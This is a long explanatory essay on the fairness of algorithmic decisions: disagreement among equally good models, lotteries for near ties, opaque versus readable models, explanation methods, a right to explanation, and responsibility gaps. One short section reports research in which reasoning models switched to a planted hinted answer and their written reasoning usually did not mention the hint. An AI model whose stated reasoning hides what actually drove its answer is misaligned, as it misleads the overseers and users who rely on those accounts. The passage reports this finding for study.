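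Other systems may show more disagreement. Earlier studies often found more, including on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have narrowed the range of models. For example, they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's risk score. They also studied only simple additive formulas. Someone about whom all 78 models agreed might still get a different prediction from a model they didn't find.

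For the disputed cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the formulas produces. They argue that doubt should legally favour the defendant, and that a prisoner usually can't see the scoring rule, let alone show that an equally good one would have treated him better. Compared with the study's basic models, this policy wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019 who stayed out of prison, but it missed nearly 80 more of those who returned. The policy also becomes more lenient with each model added to the set, so the prison service would have to decide which models to include.

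The college can't solve its problem by giving both applicants the highest score that any good model produces, because it has only one place.

### When every good model rejects the same people

A high rate of agreement among models is reassuring to a prisoner who worries that his parole depends on an engineer's choice of model, but it doesn't help someone whom all the models misjudge. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem where there are more qualified people than places. A decision-maker can then usually make many different selections that are equally good by its own standard. For example, there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants.

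The researchers used a partly synthetic version of the hospital data in which Obermeyer and colleagues had found racial bias. A patient qualified for extra care if she would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. They ran 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each for every combination of qualification standard and number of places. They produced many equally good models in four ways, such as training on different samples of records, and always gave the places to the patients with the highest predictions.

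Selections based on two equally good models gave a patient the same outcome about 95% of the time. Two selections drawn at random from all those with the same number of qualified patients did so only about 75% of the time. In one setting, about 320 of every 1,000 patients were qualified and there were 250 places. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models, depending on how the researchers produced them. Among equally sick patients, the models systematically gave Black patients lower predictions than white patients.

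The 75% benchmark relies on hindsight, because a hospital learns which patients were qualified only a year later. When it has to decide, it can't choose freely among all the equally good selections. But the qualified patients who never got a place are a problem whatever the benchmark. Switching to another equally good model would not have helped them, because the models all made the same mistakes about them.

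### The same model on a different chip

Outcomes can vary even when an institution uses only one model. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and different chips and software round differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the records and thresholds fixed and varied how the computer did the calculation. They used public data on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission.

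One of their models was a language model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They first ran it with very precise 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, strictly applied, changed none of its 204,204 decisions on any of three graphics chips. A faster mode that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, or about one in 5,000 on each. Only about 22 decisions changed on both chips, so who was affected depended partly on the hardware.

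All the changed decisions were close to the threshold. The faster mode also changed a few decisions by a small conventional neural network, all with scores within about 0.0002 of the threshold. Our two applicants are 0.003 apart, so rounding of this kind would probably not reverse their order. The statistical error of 0.03 is a much bigger problem for them.

Companies often compress models further to make them cheaper to run. Running the language model in an 8-bit format changed 4.1% of its decisions in the hospital data. In the employment data, a larger model selected 54% of people when run in an 8-bit format, compared with 45% otherwise. The 8-bit set-ups also changed the stored model or the software that ran it, so rounding during the calculation isn't the only possible cause.

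The larger model's 8-bit version also passed a fairness test that the more precise version had failed. The test allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points between the rates at which the model selected men and women. The gap was 5.7 points in the more precise version and 4.2 in the 8-bit version. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version's gap was 5.4 points, so it failed too. They conclude that passing the test did not show the 8-bit version to be fairer. An auditor should therefore test the version that the institution runs.

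None of these were real decisions about people. The smaller language model's decisions changed most when it predicted hospital readmissions, but it was barely better than guessing at that task, so a well-designed medical model might be more stable.

### Does an arbitrary refusal wrong anyone?

If a bank refused a loan only because of which chip computed its scores, it would struggle to justify the decision, but it might not have wronged the applicant. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They concentrate on hiring and lending, where the law mostly leaves the criteria to the employer or lender.

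Creel and Hellman consider several meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, an applicant may have a complaint when an employer advertises one set of criteria and uses another, but then the wrong is that the employer misled her. If it means that no rule governs the decision, the complaint doesn't fit software, which follows rules. That leaves the complaint that a decision was unreasonable because it didn't serve even a lender's own aims. They reply that this would require the lender to owe applicants a duty to pursue its own profit efficiently, and they see no reason to think it does. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but on this view she hasn't wronged the applicants she excludes.

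They accept that refusing people for some reasons, such as race, is wrong. But refusing someone because of her race is wrong even when it serves the employer's aims, so arbitrariness can't be what makes it wrong.

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion when many institutions use the same system. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about six qualified applicants in a million will be rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model, 300,000 in a million will be. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but they all wrongly reject the same people. Creel and Hellman think this exclusion needs a justification because of the harm it does, and that an arbitrary criterion can't provide one. They add that the same thing can happen when employers use different algorithms built on the same data.

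As one remedy, they suggest that each decision-maker choose at random among equally good models. The hospital results give reason to doubt that this would be enough. If equally good models produce the same outcome 95% of the time, ten employers with ten different models may still reject mostly the same people.

The argument about isolated decisions is convincing for a private lender with competitors, but weaker for a hospital or welfare office, which may owe something to the people it turns away. If two patients have an equal claim to a bed, a hospital that always gives it to the one with the slightly higher score treats their claims unequally, even if no other hospital uses the same model.

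### The case for a lottery

The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A person may have a claim to something because she needs it, deserves it or was promised it. When two people have equal claims to one bed, proportional satisfaction is impossible, and a lottery is the next best thing because it gives each of them an equal chance.

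Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare relative to each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that candidates who all receive the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, even if they all receive nothing. The hospital could therefore be perfectly fair by leaving the bed empty, but then neither patient would benefit. A lottery lets the hospital use the bed while giving both patients an equal chance of getting it.

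When claims differ in strength, Broome favours a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances. If we treated our applicants' scores as the strength of their claims, their chances would be 50.1% and 49.9%. But an applicant who scored 0.3 would still have half the chance of one who scored 0.6, which is hard to accept if the college has good evidence that the lower-scoring applicant is much less likely to finish. This is a reason to hold lotteries only among people the college can't tell apart on the evidence.

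Several research funders already do something similar, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy. In a typical *partial lottery*, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among those in between. One benefit is that panels spend less time looking for differences between proposals of similar quality.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, point out that this design moves the sharp cut-off instead of removing it. Suppose a funder has two awards, gives one to the best proposal and draws lots between the next two. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a point, enough to bring it into the lottery, its chance of an award jumps from zero to one in three, and the chances of the other two drop from one in two to one in three. On real reviews from two large computer science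 conferences, a one-point change in a single review could alter a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under two existing designs.

Their alternative, the *Clipped Linear Lottery*, makes chances rise steadily with the score:

chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1.

The funder chooses the slope w, then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With a slope of 10 and one place, b is −5.605 for our two applicants, which gives them chances of 51.5% and 48.5%. The table shows the higher scorer's chance of getting the place under three rules, still assuming a standard error of 0.03.

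| Gap between scores | Probability that the higher scorer is really better | Highest score wins | Even lottery if the gap is under 0.03 | Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 54% | 100% | 50% | 51.5% |
| 0.029 | 83% | 100% | 50% | 64.5% |
| 0.031 | 85% | 100% | 100% | 65.5% |
| 0.100 | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A change of 0.002 in the gap doubles the higher scorer's chance under the even lottery but adds one percentage point under the smooth lottery. The smooth lottery selects the better applicant less often, because an applicant who is 85% likely to be the better one still loses about a third of the time. A steeper slope would reduce this problem but make small differences in scores matter more, so the college has to decide how to weigh the two effects.

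The loss from drawing lots can be small. Jain and colleagues tested a rule that gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions. It filled the rest by a draw among twice as many patients as there were places left, with chances that depended on the predictions. They estimated that this reduced the share of places going to qualified patients by around 1%.

People may still dislike having their future decided by lottery, and Singh and Castillo cite research in which people often viewed randomisation unfavourably. Goldberg and colleagues haven't tested whether applicants would see a smooth lottery as more legitimate. A lottery among near ties also doesn't help the qualified patients whose scores are too low to enter it.

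### More data or an average of models

The college could try to break the tie by collecting more records. The standard error often shrinks with the square root of the number of records, in which case halving it takes four times as many. If the true gap is 0.003, reducing the probability of a reversed order to 5% would take about 270 times as many records, which is more students than any college has had.

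Learning something new about the two applicants is more promising. The college could give them both a short test or call their teachers. Finding out the true order would add about 10 graduates per 1,000 such decisions, so a test might be worthwhile, but only if it were cheap. The applicants would also have to wait for the result.

Another option is to average the scores of many equally good models. This makes each applicant's result depend less on which model the college happened to train. But two applicants' averages can be just as close, say 0.608 and 0.606, and the college still has only one place. If the models share most of their errors, averaging won't remove those errors either. In the hospital simulations, the average of the models selected older patients more often than a random choice among equally good selections would have. And if every college used the same average, they would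 all reject the same applicants.

### What a human adds to a near tie

The college could ask an admissions officer to choose. She improves the decision if she knows something relevant that the model doesn't, such as that one applicant's grades fell while he was caring for a sick parent. To do better than the ranking, she has to identify the stronger applicant more than 54% of the time, which is not hard for someone with new information.

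If she has only the same file, we have no reason to expect her to clear it. She may prefer one applicant's essay and sincerely believe that this settled the matter, but the college has then replaced one arbitrary choice with another and put her name on it. The rejected applicant does gain someone to question, though the officer's honest answer would be that she had to pick one of them. Her choices may also lean the same way each time. If she slightly prefers applicants from schools like her own, they will win most of the ties she breaks, whereas a lottery would favour nobody. (The section on human reviewers describes a field experiment in admissions.)

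Defenders of software can object that this holds it to a standard people don't meet. Two officers may reach different decisions on the same file, and so may one officer on different days, which is a good reason not to assume that a human choice is less arbitrary than a score. An applicant's result may depend on which officer happens to get her file, and nobody has told her this or given every applicant the same odds. People can also err in a consistent direction. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople tend to overestimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend.

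Human inconsistency has one advantage. A job applicant whom one employer misjudges has a fair chance with the next, and a welfare claimant whom one officer misjudges may do better if a different officer hears her appeal.

Inconsistency is easier to detect among models than among human officers. An office can quickly run 78 models on one file and, if they disagree, have its officers learn more about the applicant or enter her in a lottery. It can't have 78 officers review the same file, so an officer who breaks a tie rarely learns how many of her colleagues would have chosen the other applicant.

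## Decisions whose reasons cannot be read

A rejected applicant can ask an admissions officer why she chose somebody else. If software ranked the applicants, even the college may not know why one of them came out ahead. A system is *opaque* when the people it affects, or the people responsible for it, cannot find out why it produced an output.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). A company may keep its system secret, the people concerned may lack the training to understand it, or the model may be too complex for even its engineers to follow.

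The remedy for an unreadable decision depends on why it can't be read. COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, is opaque mainly because its owner treats it as a trade secret. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the owner published it. A claimant who can see a formula but can't understand it needs someone to explain it to her. Publication and explanation both help little when the model is too complex for even the explainer to understand.

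### A points score and a network of weights

Rudin gives an example of a model that almost anyone can follow. It uses five facts to estimate the risk that a person leaving prison will be arrested again within three years.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher limit | 1 more |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
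| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

A total of 0 points corresponds to a 26.9% risk of arrest, 1 point to 50.0%, 2 points to 73.1% and 3 points to 88.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a man leaves prison at 22 with two prior arrests on his file, neither for breaking a local ordinance. That gives him 2 points and an estimated risk of 73.1%. If one of the arrests belongs to somebody else with the same name, he can work out that the figure should be 50.0%. He can also see that the score counts his youth against him and ignores everything he did in prison, and object to both.

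In a neural network, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple formula to the total. A network with 1,000 inputs and two layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights. Someone who checked one multiplication per second, day and night, would need 23 days to follow a single score, and would then know only that the computer had done its sums correctly. No single weight means anything like "two prior arrests", because its effect depends on the other weights. A model like this is often called a *black box*.

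### Models that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist who builds readable models, thinks institutions should use them for serious decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An algorithm can search for such a model by minimising

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of conditions in the model,

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up for a shorter model. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a condition only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

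One search of this kind produced a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

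Rudin argues that when data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or prior arrests, readable models need not be less accurate, though many people assume they must be. When her team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team benefited more from being able to read the models, which helped them find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, a readable model did as well as a black box.

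Rudin also offers a reason to expect this, based on the Rashomon sets described in the last section. If a great many models are about equally accurate, at least one is probably simple. This is plausible, though a large set could still contain no model that people can read. Choosing a readable model over another that is about as accurate can also change who gets a loan.

The argument is weaker for photographs and X-rays, where no single pixel means anything on its own. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a known sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. People can see which parts the network matched, but how it measures the resemblance is still hard to follow.

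Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the black box, and predicts that it would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. It probably would, partly because no institution can search every possible readable model and prove that none is as accurate. Rudin's milder alternative requires anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An institution that can't show any gain in accuracy would struggle to defend the black box.

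### Dividing a score among its causes

If an institution keeps using a black-box model, engineers can try to explain its results afterwards. *Attribution methods* credit each feature with raising or lowering a score by some amount. These methods are easiest to understand when applied to a simple model, although such a model can be understood without them.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by the formula

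score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. (Unlike the default probabilities in earlier sections, a higher score is better here.) An applicant with an income of 32,000 and debts of 10,000 scores 64 − 30 = 34, so the bank refuses her. To divide the blame, an attribution method compares her with some reference applicant.

| Compared with | Due to income | Due to debt | Total gap |
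|---|---|---|---|
| the average applicant (income 36,000, debt 8,000) | −8 | −6 | −14 |
| the average accepted applicant (income 37,000, debt 6,000) | −10 | −12 | −22 |

Income is the main reason for her low score in the first comparison, and debt is in the second. Both calculations are correct. A bank that had to name one main reason could choose either by changing the reference applicant.

Explanation methods also give different results when features act together. Suppose a lender deducts 10 points only from applicants who are both self-employed and new to the area. Removing either fact restores all 10 points, so a method that removes one fact at a time attributes 10 points to each, or 20 in total. A method that starts with neither fact and adds each one separately attributes no points to either. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, average each fact's effect over every possible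 order of adding the facts, and attribute 5 points to each.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six popular methods for explaining a model's predictions, using real data that included records of defendants and loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to settle these conflicts and often picked a method they liked. The methods may measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong, but an applicant who receives one list of reasons won't know what it measures.

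Rudin makes a more basic objection to methods that explain a black box by building a simpler model to imitate it. If the imitation were perfect, the institution could use it and discard the black box. If it matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten. It can also match the results while using different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for age and criminal history. It accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, and COMPAS may use those facts in ways the simple model couldn't capture. (A formula that ignores race can still put Black defendants at a disadvantage, but the remedy would be different.)

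*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can give doctors a better working understanding of a system, make doctors and software more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. This argument is most convincing where the user can check the explanation. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis is based on a shadow in the left lung can look at the X-ray, but a borrower who is refused a loan usually cannot check the bank's explanation.

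### One refusal, two true explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Our applicant is 6 points short of acceptance. The bank could tell her that she would have been accepted with 3,000 more income, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 points, or with 2,000 less debt, which adds 3 × 2 = 6 points. Both explanations are true, and so are countless others that combine the two changes, such as 1,500 more income and 1,000 less debt.

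Somebody has to choose which change to tell her about. The obvious rule is to report the smaller one, but which is smaller depends on how the bank measures them. The change in debt is smaller in money, at 2,000 compared with 3,000 for income, but it is larger as a percentage of the current amount, at 20% compared with about 9%.

She would probably prefer the change that is easiest for her. If she is a nurse on a fixed pay scale, advice to earn more is useless, but she might be able to pay off 2,000 of debt by selling her car. If she needs the car to get to work, though, selling it could lead to her losing her job. Rudin notes that the smallest useful change differs from person to person, often because of facts that aren't in the database. The bank can reduce the problem by giving her several options, or by publishing a formula as simple as this one and letting her work out her own options.

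Counterfactuals have an advantage over imitation models because an engineer can test a counterfactual by running the changed file through the real system, even if nobody understands how the system works. A counterfactual that passes this test is reliable about this one case, but it doesn't show whether it was reasonable to weigh debt so heavily.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can explain its answer in fluent prose, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The model generates these explanations in the same way as any other text, and they are not guaranteed to be accurate records of how it reached the answer.

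Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, 39%.

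The questions came from exams and the hints were artificial. Developers have since replaced both models, so the rates may differ for newer ones. The method would also work on decisions about people. If a benefits office suspects that claimants' names affect its software's decisions, it can change the names, rerun the files and see whether the results change. This test gives much better evidence than asking the model whether names influenced it.

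### What someone who delegates has to know

A manager who gives a task to an employee still has to say what the task is, check how well he does it, and answer to other people for the result. If she gives the task to software instead, not being able to read the reasons for its decisions makes all three harder.

Someone who cannot read the software's reasons may be unable to tell whether it is doing the task she set. Rudin cites a medical network that was supposed to detect disease in X-rays but had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in the images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. A hospital that looked only at the network's accuracy might never have noticed this.

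Counting errors can show how well a system performs, but only where the errors come to light. A bank can't tell whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so the reasons for the refusal are among the few things left to examine, and a black-box system hides them.

*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes a case that shows how hard it can be to answer for a system's result. In 2015, an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself. She wanted him to move into her apartment, and the building's manager had CoreLogic screen him with a product called CrimSAFE. The report indicated a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. Mikhail had no convictions. The manager didn't know what the record contained but refused him anyway, and so couldn't tell Arroyo what she would have to disprove.

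CoreLogic could have included the missing details, so the opacity came from a design choice rather than from complexity. But a manager who relies on a model that can't be read is in much the same position. School officials in Washington, D.C., faced the same problem. From 2009 they used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. Some philosophers go further and argue that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for such decisions, a claim the next section discusses.

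People also delegate to specialists whose reasoning they can't follow, relying on the specialists' training and record. So the argument doesn't rule out every opaque tool. It applies most strongly to an official who has to justify individual decisions and can't see the outcomes of half of them.

### The case for a right to explanation

People have their own uses for an explanation of a decision about them. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that they have a right to one. On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

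Opacity threatens people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to stand up for yourself within an institution because you know its rules. You need to know what a rule says to comment on it when it is proposed, plan around it once it is in force, and challenge mistaken decisions based on it. This ability is especially important in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and private firms that control access to essential goods.

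Vredenburgh thinks people are owed the general rule, the main reasons for it, and an explanation of what they usually need to do to meet it, but not an account of every step in the calculation. Her example is an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half. The system assigns her an income of 1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and sends her a debt notice. Once she knows the method, she can see the mistake without knowing how the system handled her file.

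People may need an explanation to recognise evidence of unfairness, even if the evidence alone would be easier to provide. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination against Kyle's bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants wouldn't know what to make of a red score unless someone explained why the employer thought it mattered. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free advisers as well as explanations. Welfare claimants in Indiana lost this kind of help when the system was automated. Before then, a claimant who received a notice for "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker to find out which signature was missing.

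The right to explanation requires more for some decisions than for others, and it doesn't apply when little is at stake. When an institution imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to, it may not use a procedure so opaque that people have no chance to understand how to comply. For valuable benefits such as jobs, Vredenburgh allows more abstract explanations, as long as competing applicants can understand the rules equally well.

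Other arguments cover somewhat different decisions. MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises Seth Lazar's argument about governing power, which he thinks the public must be able to know about and challenge. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, focus on businesses and base the right on trust. European courts have begun to rule on what an explanation must contain, as the section on legal requirements describes.

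Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation is weakest on the burden of providing explanations. She considers this burden small, even for complex software, because engineers can build a simpler model with readable rules to explain the original. But this is the kind of imitation that Rudin warns about, and Vredenburgh herself holds that false explanations are useless or harmful. She accepts that some complex systems can be explained only in abstract and slightly inaccurate terms. Such an explanation may be enough for a job applicant who wants to know which qualifications to get, but not for someone appealing against a decision to stop her benefits, because the simplified rule may be wrong about her case. For decisions like that, the argument for a right to explanation supports Rudin's demand for readable models.

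Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. They think the popular versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what their supporters want. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The case of Catherine Taylor, which Rubel and colleagues also describe, gives Karlan and Kugelberg's view some support. She lost a job because a background check confused her with another Catherine Taylor who faced drug charges. She found out what the error was, but several companies still refused to fix it. A duty to correct records would have helped her more than a better explanation. But she could prove the error only because she knew what it was, which Arroyo did not, so explanations and a duty to correct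 records work best together.

### Relying on tools that pass their tests

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses such cases to question the demand for explanation in medicine. Fully justifying medical advice would mean tracing it to known causes and established principles. Medicine often lacks that knowledge, so doctors reasonably rely on treatments that have done well in careful tests. London thinks doctors can likewise rely on opaque software if tests show that it is accurate at a specific task.

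Suppose a black-box model detects 95 of every 100 cancers in a set of scans, the best readable model detects 90, and both raise the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss five more cancers in every hundred. Few patients would accept those extra misses so that their doctor could understand how the software reached its result.

This argument is strong when the outcome is clear, tests can measure it, and everyone wants the same result. Even then, the tests must reflect the conditions in which the hospital uses the software. Unlike aspirin, a network that relies on marks left by a hospital's old scanner might stop working when the hospital buys a new one. Careful testing at each hospital can catch this, so the risk is a reason to keep testing rather than to reject the tool.

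The comparison with medicine fits decisions about parole or benefits less well, because a patient can refuse a drug but a prisoner can't choose a different risk score. People also disagree about what the software should measure. A test can show that a model predicts arrests accurately, but not that arrests are a fair basis for keeping someone in prison. And accuracy doesn't help people who want to change their result. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy if they can't see how they could affect the outcome.

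### Whether software should meet a higher standard than people

Human reasons are partly hidden too, as when the admissions officer breaks a near tie. Recruiters seldom explain how they evaluated a candidate. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence of such problems and concludes that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Similarly, Emma Young (2022) reports research by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

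Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque software is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if it is, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

The first premise is partly right. An engineer can change one fact in a file and run it through the software again as often as necessary, whereas an officer shown the changed file would remember the original. But a claimant can usually ask the officer how she interpreted the rules. The second premise is weaker, because if officers and software are equally opaque, a claimant may have good reason to demand more from both.

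*When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that hiring, lending and admissions rarely depend on one person's private judgement. Institutions surround these decisions with written rules, records and appeals. The chapter cites the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons because human minds are hard to read and prone to error. An officer has to give reasons that other people can check against the file and the rules, even though she doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain. Software that takes over her work should have to meet the same requirement. This argument applies to decisions with formal procedures, and gives a private lender less reason to explain a choice that no rule required it to justify.

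Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for a double standard, under which algorithms should be more transparent than humans in certain kinds of situation. Automated driving shows why this can be reasonable. A driver's explanation of why she failed to brake is mainly about her, but a software fault can recur in every car that runs the same program, and engineers can remove it once they find it. After the crash in Tempe, investigators learned that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, and Uber corrected this. The kind of general rule that Vredenburgh wants institutions to publish, such as "brake for people in the road", would not have revealed that fault.

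## Arguments for and against reserving decisions for humans

Suppose a parole board has software that its members can understand, that engineers have tested carefully, and that makes fewer mistakes than the members do. Many people would still want a human to decide who goes free. Some think that somebody must answer for the result, or that a prisoner deserves a judge who recognises him as a person. Others object that software treats a prisoner only as one of a class of similar people, that anyone who judges others should be open to judgement too, or that a decision this serious should be made from the right motives. Critics reply that requiring a human to decide will often give people worse decisions.

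### Who answers for what the machine did

We usually blame whoever had control. If someone burns her house down with a candle, that is her fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines which keep learning after they leave the factory upset this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, so they must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose what to do.
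2. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

Matthias calls such cases responsibility gaps. He imagines a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. Another of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic that had such an expert wouldn't need the software.

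Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thinks we can't fairly blame the programmer or the commander, because the machine made the choice, and that punishing the machine makes little sense. But a just war, he says, requires that somebody can take responsibility for the deaths, since otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop this step as battles get faster.

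Both arguments depend on the step from "nobody could predict or control this" to "nobody is responsible", which is open to doubt. People often take responsibility for things they can't predict, as dog owners do for their dogs' behaviour. Some philosophers suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Matthias himself allows that a company might be responsible for selling a lift that learns if the company didn't warn buyers of the dangers. The responsibility gap is also narrower for software that stops learning before anyone uses it. A bank's model of this kind, for example, applies the same formula to every applicant, and the bank can test it first.

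A minister who has signed such a cheque can pay compensation, explain what happened and resign. Her signature doesn't show that she meant the harm or was careless, so if responsibility means deserving blame, she can't take it on by signing. The reply works better for welfare offices than for armies. A family whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped probably cares more about getting an explanation and its money back than about blame, but blame is essential for a war crime because courts should punish only the guilty.

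Whoever accepts responsibility must also be someone others can hold to it. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

An institution can also fill the gap by holding the wrong person responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* explains that workers absorb the responsibility when a system fails. It suggests asking whether they are trained to understand the system, whether anyone presses them to accept its recommendations, and whether they may reject those recommendations. Uber's operator in Tempe had no time to act on the warning. Similarly, a benefits officer who has to approve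 300 files a day and explain every departure from the score to her manager will be blamed for decisions she may have had little part in making.

The responsibility argument supports making a named person with real power over a system answerable for it. That person could be the head of the agency, who chose the software and can withdraw it, instead of the caseworker who handles each file.

### Being judged by something that can't recognise you

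Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that letting software make a decision that can ruin someone's life fails to respect that person, even when the software is right and somebody is accountable for its errors. She means *recognition respect*, which is taking seriously that the other party is a person. For such decisions, she argues, respect requires a decision-maker who understands what is at stake for that particular person, and who both makes the decision and communicates it. Software can't do this, so an insurer that lets software refuse someone a life-saving treatment fails to respect him, even if every expert would also have refused.

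Susienka limits the argument to some serious decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judges and defendants or doctors and patients. It doesn't apply to a car that has to brake in half a second. She also thinks people who hand over such decisions harm themselves by losing the ability to make them. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, has a similar worry about citizens who no longer practise moral and political judgement, although he sees the appeal of automating driving licence renewals.

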